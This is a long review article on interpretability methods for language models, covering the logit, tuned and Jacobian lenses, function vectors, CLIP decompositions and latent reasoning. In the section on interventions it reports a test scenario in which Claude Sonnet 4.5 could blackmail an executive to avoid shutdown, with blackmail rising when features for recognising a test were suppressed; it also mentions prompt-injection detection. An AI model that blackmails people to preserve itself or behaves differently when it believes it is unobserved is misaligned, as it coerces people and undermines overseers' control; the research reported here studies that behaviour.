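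The most detailed study of this route is about CLIP, a model that converts images and captions into vectors in one shared space. To classify a photo, CLIP compares the photo's vector with the vectors of captions such as "A photo of a dog". A researcher can therefore compare what a component adds to the image vector with any sentence, not just with single tokens.

*Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) first splits the image vector into direct contributions. Replacing the contributions of all MLP layers with their averages lowered classification accuracy by only 1 to 3 percentage points in three models. Nearly all the direct effect came from the last four attention layers.

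Many heads in those layers were easy to describe. For each head, the researchers searched a large pool of captions for the one whose direction captured the most variation in the head's output across images. They then removed that direction and repeated the search. The first captions chosen for one head described a semicircular arch, an isosceles triangle and an oval, while other heads specialised in colours, numbers or places. The descriptions also helped improve accuracy on a set of bird photos where the background is a misleading clue to the species. Removing the heads associated with that clue raised accuracy on the hardest group from 48% to 73%.

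The neurons in CLIP's MLP layers have very little direct effect on the output, so Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, used the formula above to follow each neuron's output through the later heads. They called the sum over all later heads the neuron's second-order effect. In a 12-layer model, these effects were largest for neurons in layers 8 to 10, just before the heads with the largest direct effects.

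Replacing the second-order effects of all neurons in layer 9 with their averages reduced accuracy to 29.6%. Replacing the activations of the same neurons, so that later components could still respond, reduced it only to 52.3%. Gandelsman and colleagues attribute the difference to self-repair. A neuron's second-order effect was also simpler than its total effect. It was significant for fewer than 2% of images, and a single direction explained 48.2% of its variance, compared with 11.0% for the total effect.

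They then described each neuron's direction as a combination of captions or words. One neuron's description combined "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet", which suggests that it responds to several unrelated things. They tested the descriptions by using them to design images that CLIP should misclassify. For example, they found words that the descriptions linked to deer, then had an image generator draw dogs together with those things. On average, CLIP misclassified 22.7 out of 100 images, compared with 6.3 for descriptions based on total effects and 0.3 for random neurons. For four other pairs of classes, it misclassified only 5 to 8 images per 100, but this was still more than with any alternative.

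The method covers only the content that heads copy. Gandelsman and colleagues left out the neurons' effects on other neurons and on queries and keys, which determine where heads attend. A related study, *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025), uses a separate term for each neuron-head pair, because a model has few heads and each deals with many concepts. Fitted lenses such as the Jacobian lens are designed to include all later routes at once.

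### Carrying an instruction

A language model can infer the task from the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →" and output "Yellow". In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) found that a few attention heads carry a representation of the task, separate from the answer to any one question. To find these heads, they gave the model examples with shuffled answers and inserted each head's average output from correct examples. They kept the heads that raised the probability of the right answer most. The function vector for the task is the sum of these heads' average outputs.

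Adding this vector about a third of the way through the layers made the model perform the task without examples. Average accuracy over six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, and from 8.2% to 83.8% in the largest LLaMA-2. With the English-to-French vector, GPT-J completed 'The word "daily" means' with "tous les jours". The effect fell sharply when the researchers added the vector in late layers, so later computation must turn the vector into an answer.

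Todd and colleagues projected the vectors into vocabulary space, then tested how much of the instruction was in the word lists. For each task, they built one new vector that matched the original's output probabilities for its top 100 tokens, and another that matched them for all 50,000 or so tokens. The table gives GPT-J's accuracy with each vector.

| Task | Some top tokens | Original vector | Match on top 100 | Match on all tokens |
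|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | lesser, counterpart, wrong | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalise | Vanilla, Copy, Adapter | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Country to capital | Moscow, Bangkok, Paris | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English to French | nonsense fragments | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Present to past | received, changed, killed | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Singular to plural | cards, stocks, helmets | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

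Most of the lists show what kind of word the answer should be, but they seldom contain enough information to make the model do the task. For French, matching the scores of all tokens nearly restored the original accuracy, so the information was in the full set of scores but not in the top 100. For capitals, even matching all tokens did badly. This may be because the matches were imperfect, and a small error in the probabilities can correspond to a large error in the vector along directions that have little effect on the scores when multiplied by U. *AlgoTrace* (2025) repeats the test with vectors for reasoning steps and also finds that the top 100 tokens aren't sufficient.

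Some vectors do have word lists that name the task. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, copied the whole residual vector at the final arrow of such a prompt into a run without examples. This preserved 80–90% of the accuracy the model achieves with examples. In LLaMA 13B, the vectors' top ten tokens included "alphabet" and "preceding" for finding the previous letter, and "English" for translating from French, though none of these words appeared in the prompts. Most of the other tokens in both lists had no obvious connection to the task.

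Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested function vectors more widely, on 12 tasks and six models (the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B). Each task had eight differently worded prompts. Here the function vector was the average residual vector at the end of prompts with examples, minus the average for prompts without them. Nadaf tried different layers and strengths and kept the best result.

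Many vectors worked well, with up to 100% accuracy for plurals and 98% for past tenses. They usually also worked on prompts with different wording. In the base Llama, accuracy for capitals fell only from 66.5% to 63.2%, though for Spanish translation it fell from 83.3% to 65.6%. The angle between two prompts' vectors barely predicted whether one prompt's vector would work on the other prompt. After accounting for the task, the angle explained at most 1.1 percentage points more of the variation.

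The projections of these vectors were poor. Even for tasks with over 90% accuracy, the top 50 tokens included fragments such as "deo", "aber" and "oman". On average, only 0.3% to 3.5% of the top tokens were correct answers, depending on the model. The main exception was naming a word's first letter, where the vector promoted single letters but not the right ones.

Nadaf presents this as an extension of Todd and colleagues' observation, but most of the lists Todd and colleagues reported were understandable. They built their vectors by adding up the outputs of selected heads, whereas Nadaf subtracts whole residual vectors. Nadaf's score is also stricter, because a plural noun counts only if it is one of the task's own answers. The fragments suggest that many of the vectors really are unreadable, but the result may not hold for every way of extracting an instruction.

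Nadaf also compared steering with the logit lens, applied to the residual stream without the function vector. The lens succeeded if the answer's first token was among the top ten in more than 10% of examples at some layer. Steering succeeded if accuracy was above 10%. Of the 72 combinations of task and model, 58 passed both tests, 10 passed only the steering test, 3 passed only the lens test, and 1 passed neither. The three lens-only cases contradict the paper's statement that steering accuracy equals or exceeds lens accuracy in every case.

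Not all ten cases show hidden information. At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's own prediction. For capitals in the base Llama, the lens was most accurate at that layer, at 5.6%, so without the vector the model rarely had the capital among its ten most likely next tokens. The steering test was also more lenient, because the answer could appear anywhere in the next few tokens. A model that wrote "the city of Paris" would pass it, but the lens test covered only the first of those tokens.

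Nadaf tested whether other methods could recover the answer from the stream where the logit lens failed. The first was a restricted tuned lens, which was fitted to rescale and shift each coordinate but could not rotate the vector. It recovered the answer in only 1 of 14 cases (this check included 14 logit lens failures, not 10). Its failures don't rule out that the answer was present in rotated coordinates.

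The second was a nonlinear probe, a small neural network trained to predict the answer from the residual vector and tested on new words. As a control, Nadaf trained an identical network on shuffled answers. The probe counted as successful if it ranked the answer in its top ten at least 10% of the time and beat the control by at least 5 percentage points. It met both criteria in 5 of the 10 cases.

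| Task and model | Steering | Logit lens | Probe | Control | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital, Llama base | 88% | 5.6% | 39.6% | 12.5% | yes |
| Category, Llama base | 40% | 2.3% | 44.1% | 18.4% | yes |
| First letter, Llama tuned | 96% | 4.7% | 49.3% | 30.9% | yes |
| First letter, Gemma tuned | 100% | 8.1% | 91.2% | 34.6% | yes |
| Capital, Mistral tuned | 54% | 5.6% | 11.8% | 0.7% | yes |
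| First letter, Llama base | 46% | 0.0% | 33.1% | 30.9% | no |
| Colour, Llama base | 48% | 2.4% | 82.4% | 88.2% | no |
| Colour, Gemma tuned | 90% | 5.9% | 88.2% | 93.4% | no |
| Colour, Mistral tuned | 88% | 7.1% | 88.2% | 98.5% | no |
| Synonym, Mistral tuned | 44% | 9.1% | 4.9% | 4.2% | no |

The steering figures here seem higher than the averages over all eight prompts. For naming a thing's category in the base Llama, the paper elsewhere reports an average of 8.5%, below the threshold for success.

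Nadaf concludes that the last five cases are invisible to every decoder in the study, but the probe could not have shown whether that is true for most of them. The colour task has only about eight different answers, so a probe can get nearly everything right by always listing all the colours in its top ten. In tasks where almost every word has its own answer, the probe was tested on answers that were not in its training data. It did badly even where the information was clearly present. For past tenses in the base Llama, it scored 5.6%, while the logit lens scored 67.8%.

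Reading the stream after adding the vector is a more direct test of what the vector does. In the tuned Mistral, adding the vector raised the lens's accuracy for colours from about 1% to 92%, so the vector led the model to write the answer in output coordinates. In the base Llama, the lens's accuracy for capitals never exceeded 7.8%, even though steering worked. Nadaf suggests that function vectors in Llama and Gemma change attention or neuron activity without leaving a readable answer in between. The lens would also miss any answer that came a few words later, which could explain some of the gap between its accuracy and the success of steering.

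### Concepts without a token

Many concepts have no token of their own. If the top token is "New", the component may be promoting New York, New Zealand or just the adjective, and the projection doesn't show which. In CLIP, researchers can measure what single words leave out, because its output space also represents whole sentences. Gandelsman and colleagues rebuilt neurons' directions from either common English words or image descriptions, then checked how well CLIP classified images with the rebuilt directions.

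With only a few items per neuron, descriptions worked better than single words. One neuron's first description was "Picture with falling snowflakes", while its top words were "snowy", "frost", "closings" and "advent". The gap closed as the lists grew, and with 128 items per neuron the accuracy approached that of the original model. A long list of words can therefore convey much of what a sentence does, though few people would recognise the concept from it. The descriptions also had an advantage in this test, because a language model had written them for the same classes of images that CLIP then classified.

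A direction can also stand for different concepts in different texts. Sun and colleagues describe pairs of features in the middle layers of Gemma 2 that seem to mark which of a text's main topics is currently active. The same pair separated facts about casinos from a search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. They steered the model with such features and had a language model judge which side of the pair each continuation matched. The judge found 2–5% of continuations unclear when it had examples from the same text, and 53–80% when the examples came from other texts. If these features mark whichever topic is current, no fixed word list could describe them.

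The problem is most pressing for models that reason in vectors instead of words. Most reasoning models write out their intermediate steps as text. A latent reasoning model instead feeds its final-layer vector back in as the next input. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) studied two such designs, Coconut and CODI, using small language models that generate six of these vectors before answering.

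Dilgren and Wiegreffe first checked whether the models needed these vectors. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer even when the reasoning was stopped before it began. Any explanation read from those vectors would therefore describe steps that the answer didn't depend on. On arithmetic word problems, the models did need some of the vectors, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe projected those.

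In one problem, the model must work out how long someone spent on three crosswords of 10 minutes each and eight sudokus of 5 minutes each. The top tokens of successive vectors included 30, 40 and 70, which are the two products and their sum. To check for this pattern on many problems, the researchers searched each vector's top ten tokens for the numbers in a known correct solution, requiring each step's inputs to appear before its result. They found complete solutions for 65–93% of the problems that a model answered correctly, depending on the model, and for fewer of those it answered wrongly.

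The projections show the numbers in a step such as "5 × 8 = 40", but the full step takes several tokens, and the operation has to come from the known solution. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also tried to recover the steps without a known solution. They generated possible steps for each vector, then changed the numbers in the problem and checked whether the projections changed accordingly. This gave a verified solution for most correct answers but only a minority of wrong ones, so the method works less well for explaining errors.

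Both designs learned from written solutions, which probably leads them to keep familiar intermediate results in readable form. In three of the four models, ten tokens covered at least 90% of the probability for a typical problem, but they were a small part of the distribution in the CODI version of Llama, where covering that much took 5,000 tokens. CODI also passes each vector through a small trained network before feeding it back in, so the next step does not receive exactly the vector that the researchers projected.

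## Do fitted lenses repair the reading?

Some vectors are hard to read because they are in coordinates that the output matrix U doesn't use. A fitted lens multiplies such a vector by a matrix estimated from text before applying U. In the last section's example, a neuron's vector favoured token A only after a later head moved it to another coordinate. If later heads make the same move in most texts, a researcher can build that move into the matrix and see what the neuron's vector eventually contributes to the output. The logit lens is the special case in which this matrix leaves every vector unchanged.

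Researchers have estimated the matrix either by training it to predict the model's output or by averaging derivatives. The two methods can give very different words for the same vector.

### The tuned lens

In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Nora Belrose and colleagues fitted a separate map for each layer. The later layers, which the logit lens skips, may add much the same vector whatever the text, and a state without it can be unlike anything that the final normalisation and U normally receive. The researchers therefore added a constant vector b. They also multiplied the state h by a matrix T, because the directions in which states vary drift from layer to layer. The result is

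tuned lens(h) = softmax(norm(T h + b) · U)

They trained T and b to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's final prediction and the lens's prediction, leaving the model unchanged. Because the target is the model's prediction and not the true next word, adding facts to the map that the model lacks would not reduce the divergence. Each map took 250 training steps, and training the maps for all of a model's layers took less than an hour on a machine with eight GPUs.

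Belrose and colleagues measured the plain logit lens's bias by averaging each token's probability over a large sample of text and comparing the averages with those of the final layer. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the averages differed by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final predictions of Pythia's 160-million and 12-billion-parameter models differ by only 0.0068 bits. The logit lens therefore favours certain tokens regardless of the text, and a word's probability may seem to rise from layer to layer only because the bias against it is shrinking.

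The failures differed between model families. In BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the logit lens often ranked the input token first in more than half of the layers. The tuned lens was much less biased and came closer to the final prediction in all the families tested, including on a model with 20 billion parameters. A map trained for one layer usually worked on neighbouring layers too. Maps trained on LLaMA 13B also worked almost as well on Vicuna, a chat model fine-tuned from it, so the fine-tuning must have left the coordinates mostly unchanged.

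The researchers then tested whether the lens relies on the same directions as the model. They searched for the direction whose removal changed the lens's output most, then for the next most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on. They removed each direction from the model's own states by replacing the states' component along it with the average value. In layer 18 of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, a direction's influence on the lens had a rank correlation of 0.89 with its influence on the model. No direction had a large effect on the lens but little effect on the model.

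"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" reports a test on a smaller Pythia model. The test replaced the hidden state's values along the ten most influential directions with values from another text, then compared how the lens's prediction and the model's final prediction changed. The changes agreed more in later layers, and somewhat more for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

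They also used the tuned lens to detect prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker inserts into a prompt. The lens's probabilities for the possible answers at each layer separated attacked from normal prompts almost perfectly on five of nine tasks. But a detector that measured how unusual the middle layer's vectors were, without projecting them into the vocabulary, did at least as well on eight of the nine. Accurate detection is therefore little evidence that the lens's words describe what happens inside the model.

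### Predicting the answer too early

The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final prediction, and it can do so using any information in the hidden state, including information the model doesn't use. Suppose a state has two coordinates, p and q, that are always equal in the training text, and later layers compute the logit of "red" as 2p. A map that gives p and q weights of 2 and 0 predicts this logit perfectly, and so does one with weights of 1 and 1. A penalty on large weights favours the second map. A neuron that writes only to q will then appear to promote "red", although it doesn't affect that logit.

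The causal test above would not reveal this error. In this example, the search would find the direction in which p and q rise together, and removing that direction would change both the lens's output and the model's.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, provides evidence of this problem. The paper compares lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with layers numbered by percentage of the model's depth. On one prompt, the model had to work out that the question was about Mars before it could answer "red". The tuned lens ranked "red" first from layer 38 onward. The logit lens was unreadable before about layer 58, but then showed both "Mars" and "red".

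In the first third of the layers, the tuned lens's matrix T hardly changed the direction of any token's vector. Almost all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens there came from the constant b, which is the same for every text. So the tuned lens predicted the output better in these layers mostly because it had learned which tokens the model usually predicts.

### Averaging derivatives

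Gurnee and colleagues proposed the Jacobian lens as an alternative. If one adds a tiny vector to the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, the final residual vector changes at that position and at every later one. A matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, gives the size and direction of each change. The lens averages these matrices:

J = average over t, t′ ≥ t and prompts of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t)

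Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(norm(J h) · U)

Each layer has its own matrix J. The researchers used 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. For Sonnet 4.5, they measured the change just before the last layer, because including that layer sometimes added noise. In the example with p and q, the derivative gives the correct weights of 2 and 0, because changing q alone has no effect.

They average over prompts because the derivative for a single prompt mixes a vector's general effect on the model's output with effects specific to that prompt. Strengthening the idea of a spider may make "8" more likely in a question about legs and "web" more likely in a story about a barn. Averaging over many prompts shrinks these specific effects. The effect shared across prompts is usually that the model becomes more likely to say "spider".

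Later positions matter because models often retrieve information before it is needed. In an example from *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, an outside assessment that Anthropic requested, a model that reads the name "Michael Jordan" retrieves facts such as "basketball" before it is clear whether the text will mention the sport. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word but could plausibly appear later. According to the review, versions of the lens that use only the current position did just slightly better than the logit lens in Anthropic's tests.

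### Swapping a spider for an ant

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The Jacobian lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model used it, they exchanged the amounts of two lens vectors in the state. Let V be the matrix whose two columns are the vectors for "spider" and "ant", and V⁺ its pseudo-inverse. Then c = V⁺h gives the two amounts, and the edited state is

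h′ = h + V(swap(c) − c)

If the state contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", it contains 1 unit of "spider" and 5 of "ant" afterwards. The part of the state at right angles to both vectors stays the same. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

Across 50 questions with one hidden step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the hidden concept had to happen earlier in the model than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17%. This is evidence against the possibility that the swaps worked without any hidden step, because the "spider" vector contained some of the answer "8".

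Whether a swap worked also depended on the type of concept. The researchers swapped countries, months, animals and numbers in sentences that asked different things about them, such as a country's capital or language. The answer changed as expected in 42 of 48 trials for countries and in none of 48 for numbers. The model may store small numbers along directions that don't match their tokens, or it may not use these directions for arithmetic with small numbers.

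In a further experiment, they represented each hidden concept without using the lens, by averaging states from prompts that implied it. They then approximated this vector by a sum of 25 lens vectors, which accounted for 10–15% of its variance. Swapping this part alone changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the much larger remainder changed it in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers held the lens vectors' amounts at their original values. In these questions, the lens isolates a small part of the vector that produces most of its effect on the answers.

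Interventions are harder to interpret when the model writes a long response. In one test scenario, Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant that could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. With the lens vectors for words such as "fake" and "fictional" removed, the model wrote that the situation was a test 3% of the time, down from 71%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 responses. The review's objection is that the edit may only stop the model from writing certain words, and the words it has written influence what it does next. The experiment can't separate the effect of a silent belief that the situation is fake from the effect of writing that belief down.

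### Which lens is better depends on the test

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts with a known hidden concept, scoring how high the concept ranked in each lens's word list. The Jacobian lens did best on every set. Its lead over the logit lens was small for multi-step facts and associations, but large for multilingual prompts, arithmetic, rhymes and misspellings. On multi-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's vector for the hidden concept changed the model's output about twice as much as removing either other lens's vector for it.

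The order was almost reversed for predicting the next token.

| Lens | Map applied before U | Finding hidden concepts | Predicting the next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | none | second | second through most of the model |
| Tuned lens | trained to match the final prediction | worst | best |
| Jacobian lens | average derivative | best | worst through most of the model |

The test for hidden concepts was lenient. All the concepts were single tokens, and a lens got credit if the concept appeared at any layer, however many irrelevant words appeared with it. So the test doesn't measure how often a researcher who doesn't know the answer would be misled. The review predicts that the lens will produce many false positives, and recommends it more for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that some readings make no sense and that they haven't measured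 how often this happens.

In roughly the first third of the layers, the Jacobian lens produced mostly noise. The researchers don't know whether these layers lack concepts that the model could put into words, or whether the lens fails to read them. An experiment that didn't use the lens suggests that the model's internal state does change at this depth. The researchers replaced the embedding of a country's name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings. In early layers the state reflected the proportions of the mixture, but from about layer 38 it was usually close to the state for one country or the other.

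### Reading a single component

The same map also applies to what a component writes. If a neuron in layer ℓ has write vector v, the score of token k is (J v)·u_k, where J is the matrix for the stream just after that layer. Unlike the ordinary projection, this score includes the average effect of v through later layers.

Gurnee and colleagues give several examples from Claude. One sparse autoencoder feature was most active on technical passages about topics such as neutron capture, so it looked like a feature for scientific writing. Its Jacobian lens list included "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". Suppressing it in the blackmail scenario reduced the number of responses in which the model said it was being tested from 28 to 10 out of 50. For a transcoder feature, they projected both the direction that activates it and the direction it writes. The first list contained common French words and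 words for water in several languages, and the second was mostly "eau", French for water, and fragments of it.

Even at the best layer, only about 15% of sparse autoencoder features had such clear lists, concentrated on a few tokens, not counting features that mainly promote the next token. Many of the others tracked things like the loop variable in code or the first digit of a page range, but their top tokens were unrelated to what they tracked. The examples also don't show that the new lists predict a component's effects better. Lee and colleagues' similar correction improved prediction only slightly, in much smaller models.

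The new scores also can't divide a logit among components. Because J is linear, the scores of all the vectors in a state add up to the state's score before normalisation. But a component's score includes what it causes later components to write, and the scores of those later components count the same writing again. The table applies this to the three ways a later component B can respond to an earlier component A. It assumes that B responds in proportion to A's signal and that the average derivative is correct for this prompt.

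| Case | Direct shares of A and B | Actual logit difference | Jacobian scores of A and B | Sum of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relay | 0 and 2 | 2 | 2 and 2 | 4 |
| Erasure | 2 and −2 | 0 | 0 and −2 | −2 |
| Backup | 2 and 0 | 2 | 0 and 0 | 0 |

The Jacobian score correctly measures A's effect as a relay, which direct logit attribution omits. In the other two cases, the score correctly predicts that weakening A would not change the output. But none of the sums matches the actual logit difference.

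### When an average derivative is a good summary

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, asked how the average derivative relates to an ordinary linear fit. Let f be the function that turns a state h into the average of the final states that follow. A theorem by the statistician Charles Stein says that if h has a Gaussian distribution and f is smooth, then

average of ∂f/∂h = Cov(f(h), h) · Cov(h)⁻¹

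The right side is the slope of the best linear fit. For example, if f(h) = h³ and h is a single number with a standard Gaussian distribution, the average derivative and the fitted slope are both 3. If h is always either 1 or −1, the average derivative is still 3, but the fitted slope is 1.

Yan and colleagues estimated two sources of error in Qwen3-8B. f is curved, so no linear map can reproduce it exactly, and the states aren't Gaussian, so the average derivative differs from the best linear fit. Both errors were larger in early layers, which may be why the lens fails there. Their formula for the total error is questionable because it adds a squared prediction error to a squared difference between matrices, and the two have different units.

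In a real transformer, the Jacobian lens can differ from a regression because the final states depend on other positions as well as on h. If the word "planet" occurs earlier in the text, it may influence both h and the answer. A regression on h then attributes part of the earlier word's influence to h, whereas the derivative used by the Jacobian lens holds the states at other positions fixed. If the theorem's conditions held, the lens would be a regression, and it would also attribute to a vector the influence of things that merely accompany it. Gurnee and colleagues mention the dependence on other positions, and the non-Gaussian states, as reasons why the theorem holds only loosely.

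Yan and colleagues also found that a few pairs of positions contributed most of the average. Many of these pairs linked a position to itself or a near neighbour, and others involved a few positions that influence, or are influenced by, much of the text. When they rebuilt the lens from the 20% of pairs with the largest derivatives, a hidden concept appeared in the top ten at 22.1 combinations of layer and position per prompt, up from 18.7 for the original lens. Keeping only 1% of the pairs lowered the number to 16.5. Weighting all positions equally, as the original lens does, is therefore not the best choice for this purpose, and each choice of weights gives somewhat different words.

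### Replications on other models

The review reports a partial replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, using a lens fitted on 25 prompts. Reading and swapping hidden concepts worked for multilingual prompts, as did the misspelling test. The rhyme and arithmetic experiments failed, which the review attributes to possible mistakes or a weaker model. For multi-step facts, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the hidden concept. The test facts may have been too easy, with pairs such as France and Paris whose vectors are closely related. If so, the swaps don't show that this model takes a separate hidden step.

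The fitted lens did less well in a small replication on GPT-2. The experimenter measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token on 60 prompts. The logit lens did better than the fitted lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. The fitted lens was first fitted on only 30 sequences, but this is probably not the main reason it failed. Refitting it on 150 sequences made little difference, and in Gurnee and colleagues' tests on Claude, a lens fitted on ten prompts beat both other lenses at finding hidden concepts.

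The choice of test matters more. The replication didn't test hidden concepts, and the Jacobian lens was also the worst at predicting the next token in Claude. GPT-2 is also unusually easy to read with the logit lens. It is harder to dismiss the replication's finding that the Jacobian lens also did worse at predicting tokens up to five positions ahead, since the lens is meant to capture what the model may say later. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each sequence greatly improved the lens's next-token rankings in early layers, so a few unusual positions had probably distorted the average. Even then, it did worse than the logit lens at every layer of GPT-2 small. A researcher working with a small model can't assume that the Jacobian lens is an improvement.

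### The text used for fitting

Any fitted lens depends on a sample of text. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the choice of text matters by fitting Jacobian lenses on 100 English or 100 Chinese texts and applying them to the same states. At layer 22 of Ministral-3-8B, the English and Chinese lenses had different top tokens on all 80 prompts. At the three later layers tested, they disagreed on 64–85% of prompts. Two lenses fitted on different texts in the same language disagreed on at most 10%, so sampling noise can't explain the result.

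In Qwen3.5-9B, lenses fitted on English and Chinese texts gave different readings on 51–80% of prompts, depending on the layer. With 300 texts per language instead of 100, the range was 54–79%. English and German lenses differed on up to 87% of prompts, so different scripts aren't the only cause. Lenses fitted by regression also gave different readings depending on the language. Even when fitted on the same English texts, a Jacobian lens and a regression lens had different top tokens on 49–92% of prompts.

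When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the lens showed the English word "big" in the middle layers, and they suggested that the model in some sense thinks in English. A result from He and colleagues weakens this common argument about multilingual models. They gave Qwen a Chinese prompt about the capital of the UK, and for the same state, the English lens gave "London" and the Chinese lens gave "伦敦", the Chinese name for London. Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the vectors for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer", and Claude's Chinese answer changed to match. This shows that Claude uses those directions, but a lens fitted on Chinese text might label the same directions with Chinese words.

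To find out what the disagreeing lenses had in common, He and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the unembedding vectors. It writes each token's vector as

u_k = μ + Σ z_kᵢ dᵢ + r_k

where μ is the average unembedding vector, the dᵢ are directions shared by many tokens, and r_k is what remains unexplained. If x is the vector that a lens passes to U, direction i contributes z_kᵢ(x·dᵢ) to the score of token k. For the prompt about the UK, the same direction contributed most to both "London" and "伦敦".

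At the Ministral layer where the English and Chinese lenses' top tokens always differed, the same direction made the largest contribution to both tokens on 44–45% of prompts. At the next layer tested, this rose to 76–78%. Over all directions, the contributions to the two lenses' top tokens had an average cosine of about 0.70, compared with 0.98–0.99 for two lenses fitted on the same language and below 0.10 for unrelated concepts. So the two lenses often give a state roughly the same meaning, even when their top words differ. The evidence from shared directions is limited, because an autoencoder trained from a different random start can divide the same score differently.

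### What a better map leaves open

Fitted lenses repair part of the coordinate problem. The tuned lens gives plausible predictions where the logit lens gives input tokens, and the Jacobian lens finds hidden concepts at layers where the logit lens gives fragments. But many concepts have no token, and fitting a lens doesn't change that. For example, the closest the Jacobian lens came on a question whose hidden step was photosynthesis was the fragment "phot".

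Gurnee and colleagues tried to fix this with a "template lens" for about 12,700 common words. They had Claude write short passages leading up to each word, then averaged the model's states just before the word would appear. They subtracted the average for all words from this average and multiplied the result by the inverse covariance of the states. The template lens found "photosynthesis", and it worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens. Swapping its vector for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the model's answer for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. However, the lens sometimes skipped ahead to the final answer, as the tuned lens does. Both are fitted to the text that comes next, so both can pick up whatever predicts it.

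A word's presence in a lens's output also doesn't show that the model is using it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in languages such as Spanish, without naming the language, and set it different tasks. The language's name appeared in the Jacobian lens about equally often across the tasks. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed the answer when the model had to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it, but had almost no effect when the model had to continue the passage or notice a sentence in another language.

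The lens also failed to show some information the model was using. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in roughly the right places, so it must have kept track of their length. Yet almost no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping the vectors for numbers in the forties with the vectors for numbers in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the model had to state the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed its answer.

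## Do the readable parts add up to an explanation of a prediction?

A researcher can explain a whole prediction only if the additivity claim and the readout claim both hold for it. A manageable number of components must account for the output, and their word lists must describe what they do in that prediction.

Oskin made a thorough attempt to explain predictions from readable parts in eighteen models. Oskin trained six of them and took the other twelve, which have 124 million to 7 billion parameters, from other groups. The most detailed results come from a baseline model with the architecture of the smallest GPT-2. Oskin treats each MLP neuron as a component and splits each attention head into its 64 channels, so that every component adds a fixed write vector multiplied by a number. The baseline has 46,080 components.

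### Counting the components behind a prediction

Oskin split the predicted token's logit, minus the average logit of the vocabulary, into one contribution per component. The calculation holds the scale fixed and leaves out the embeddings. The sum of the contributions is the net. Oskin then ranked the components and counted how many it takes to reach 90% of the total. Because many contributions are negative, the count depends on how the total is defined.

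Suppose a model has three large contributions of 4, 3 and 2, another 200 of +0.1 each, and 190 of −0.1 each. The net is 9 + 20 − 19 = 10, and the three large contributions make up 90% of it. The positive contributions add up to 29, and reaching 90% of that takes 174 contributions. The absolute values add up to 48, and reaching 90% of that takes 345.

| Total used | Components needed in the example | Components needed in Oskin's baseline |
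|---|---|---|
| Net | 3 | 53 |
| Positive contributions only | 174 | 11,974 |
| Absolute values | 345 | 23,971 |

The baseline's counts are medians over 115 predictions to which the model gave a probability of at least 0.3. The negative contributions typically add up to 20 times the net in this model, and the median across all eighteen models is seven times. For the twelve outside models, the count ranged from 31 to 330 when Oskin used the net as the denominator, and from 3,291 to 210,394 with absolute values. So a claim that a prediction rests on a few dozen components, or on many thousands, means little unless the denominator is stated.

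### Do the cancelling terms matter?

One good reason to use the net is that the absolute total depends on how finely one divides the model. Splitting a component that contributes 1 into parts that contribute 6 and −5 raises the absolute total from 1 to 11 but leaves the net unchanged. Keeping the sign also helps to find components that specifically affect the predicted token. When Oskin removed the 16 components with the largest signed contributions, the token's logit fell 5.1 times as much as other logits changed on average. For the 16 with the largest absolute contributions, the ratio was 2.9.

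These are reasons to keep the sign, but they don't show that 53 components explain the prediction and that one can ignore the other 46,027. After reaching 90% of the net, the running sum keeps climbing as one continues down the list, to about 21 times the net, before the negative contributions bring it back down. Oskin points out that raising the threshold from 90% to 99% adds only 16–25% more components, but a sum climbing that high would pass both marks quickly in any case.

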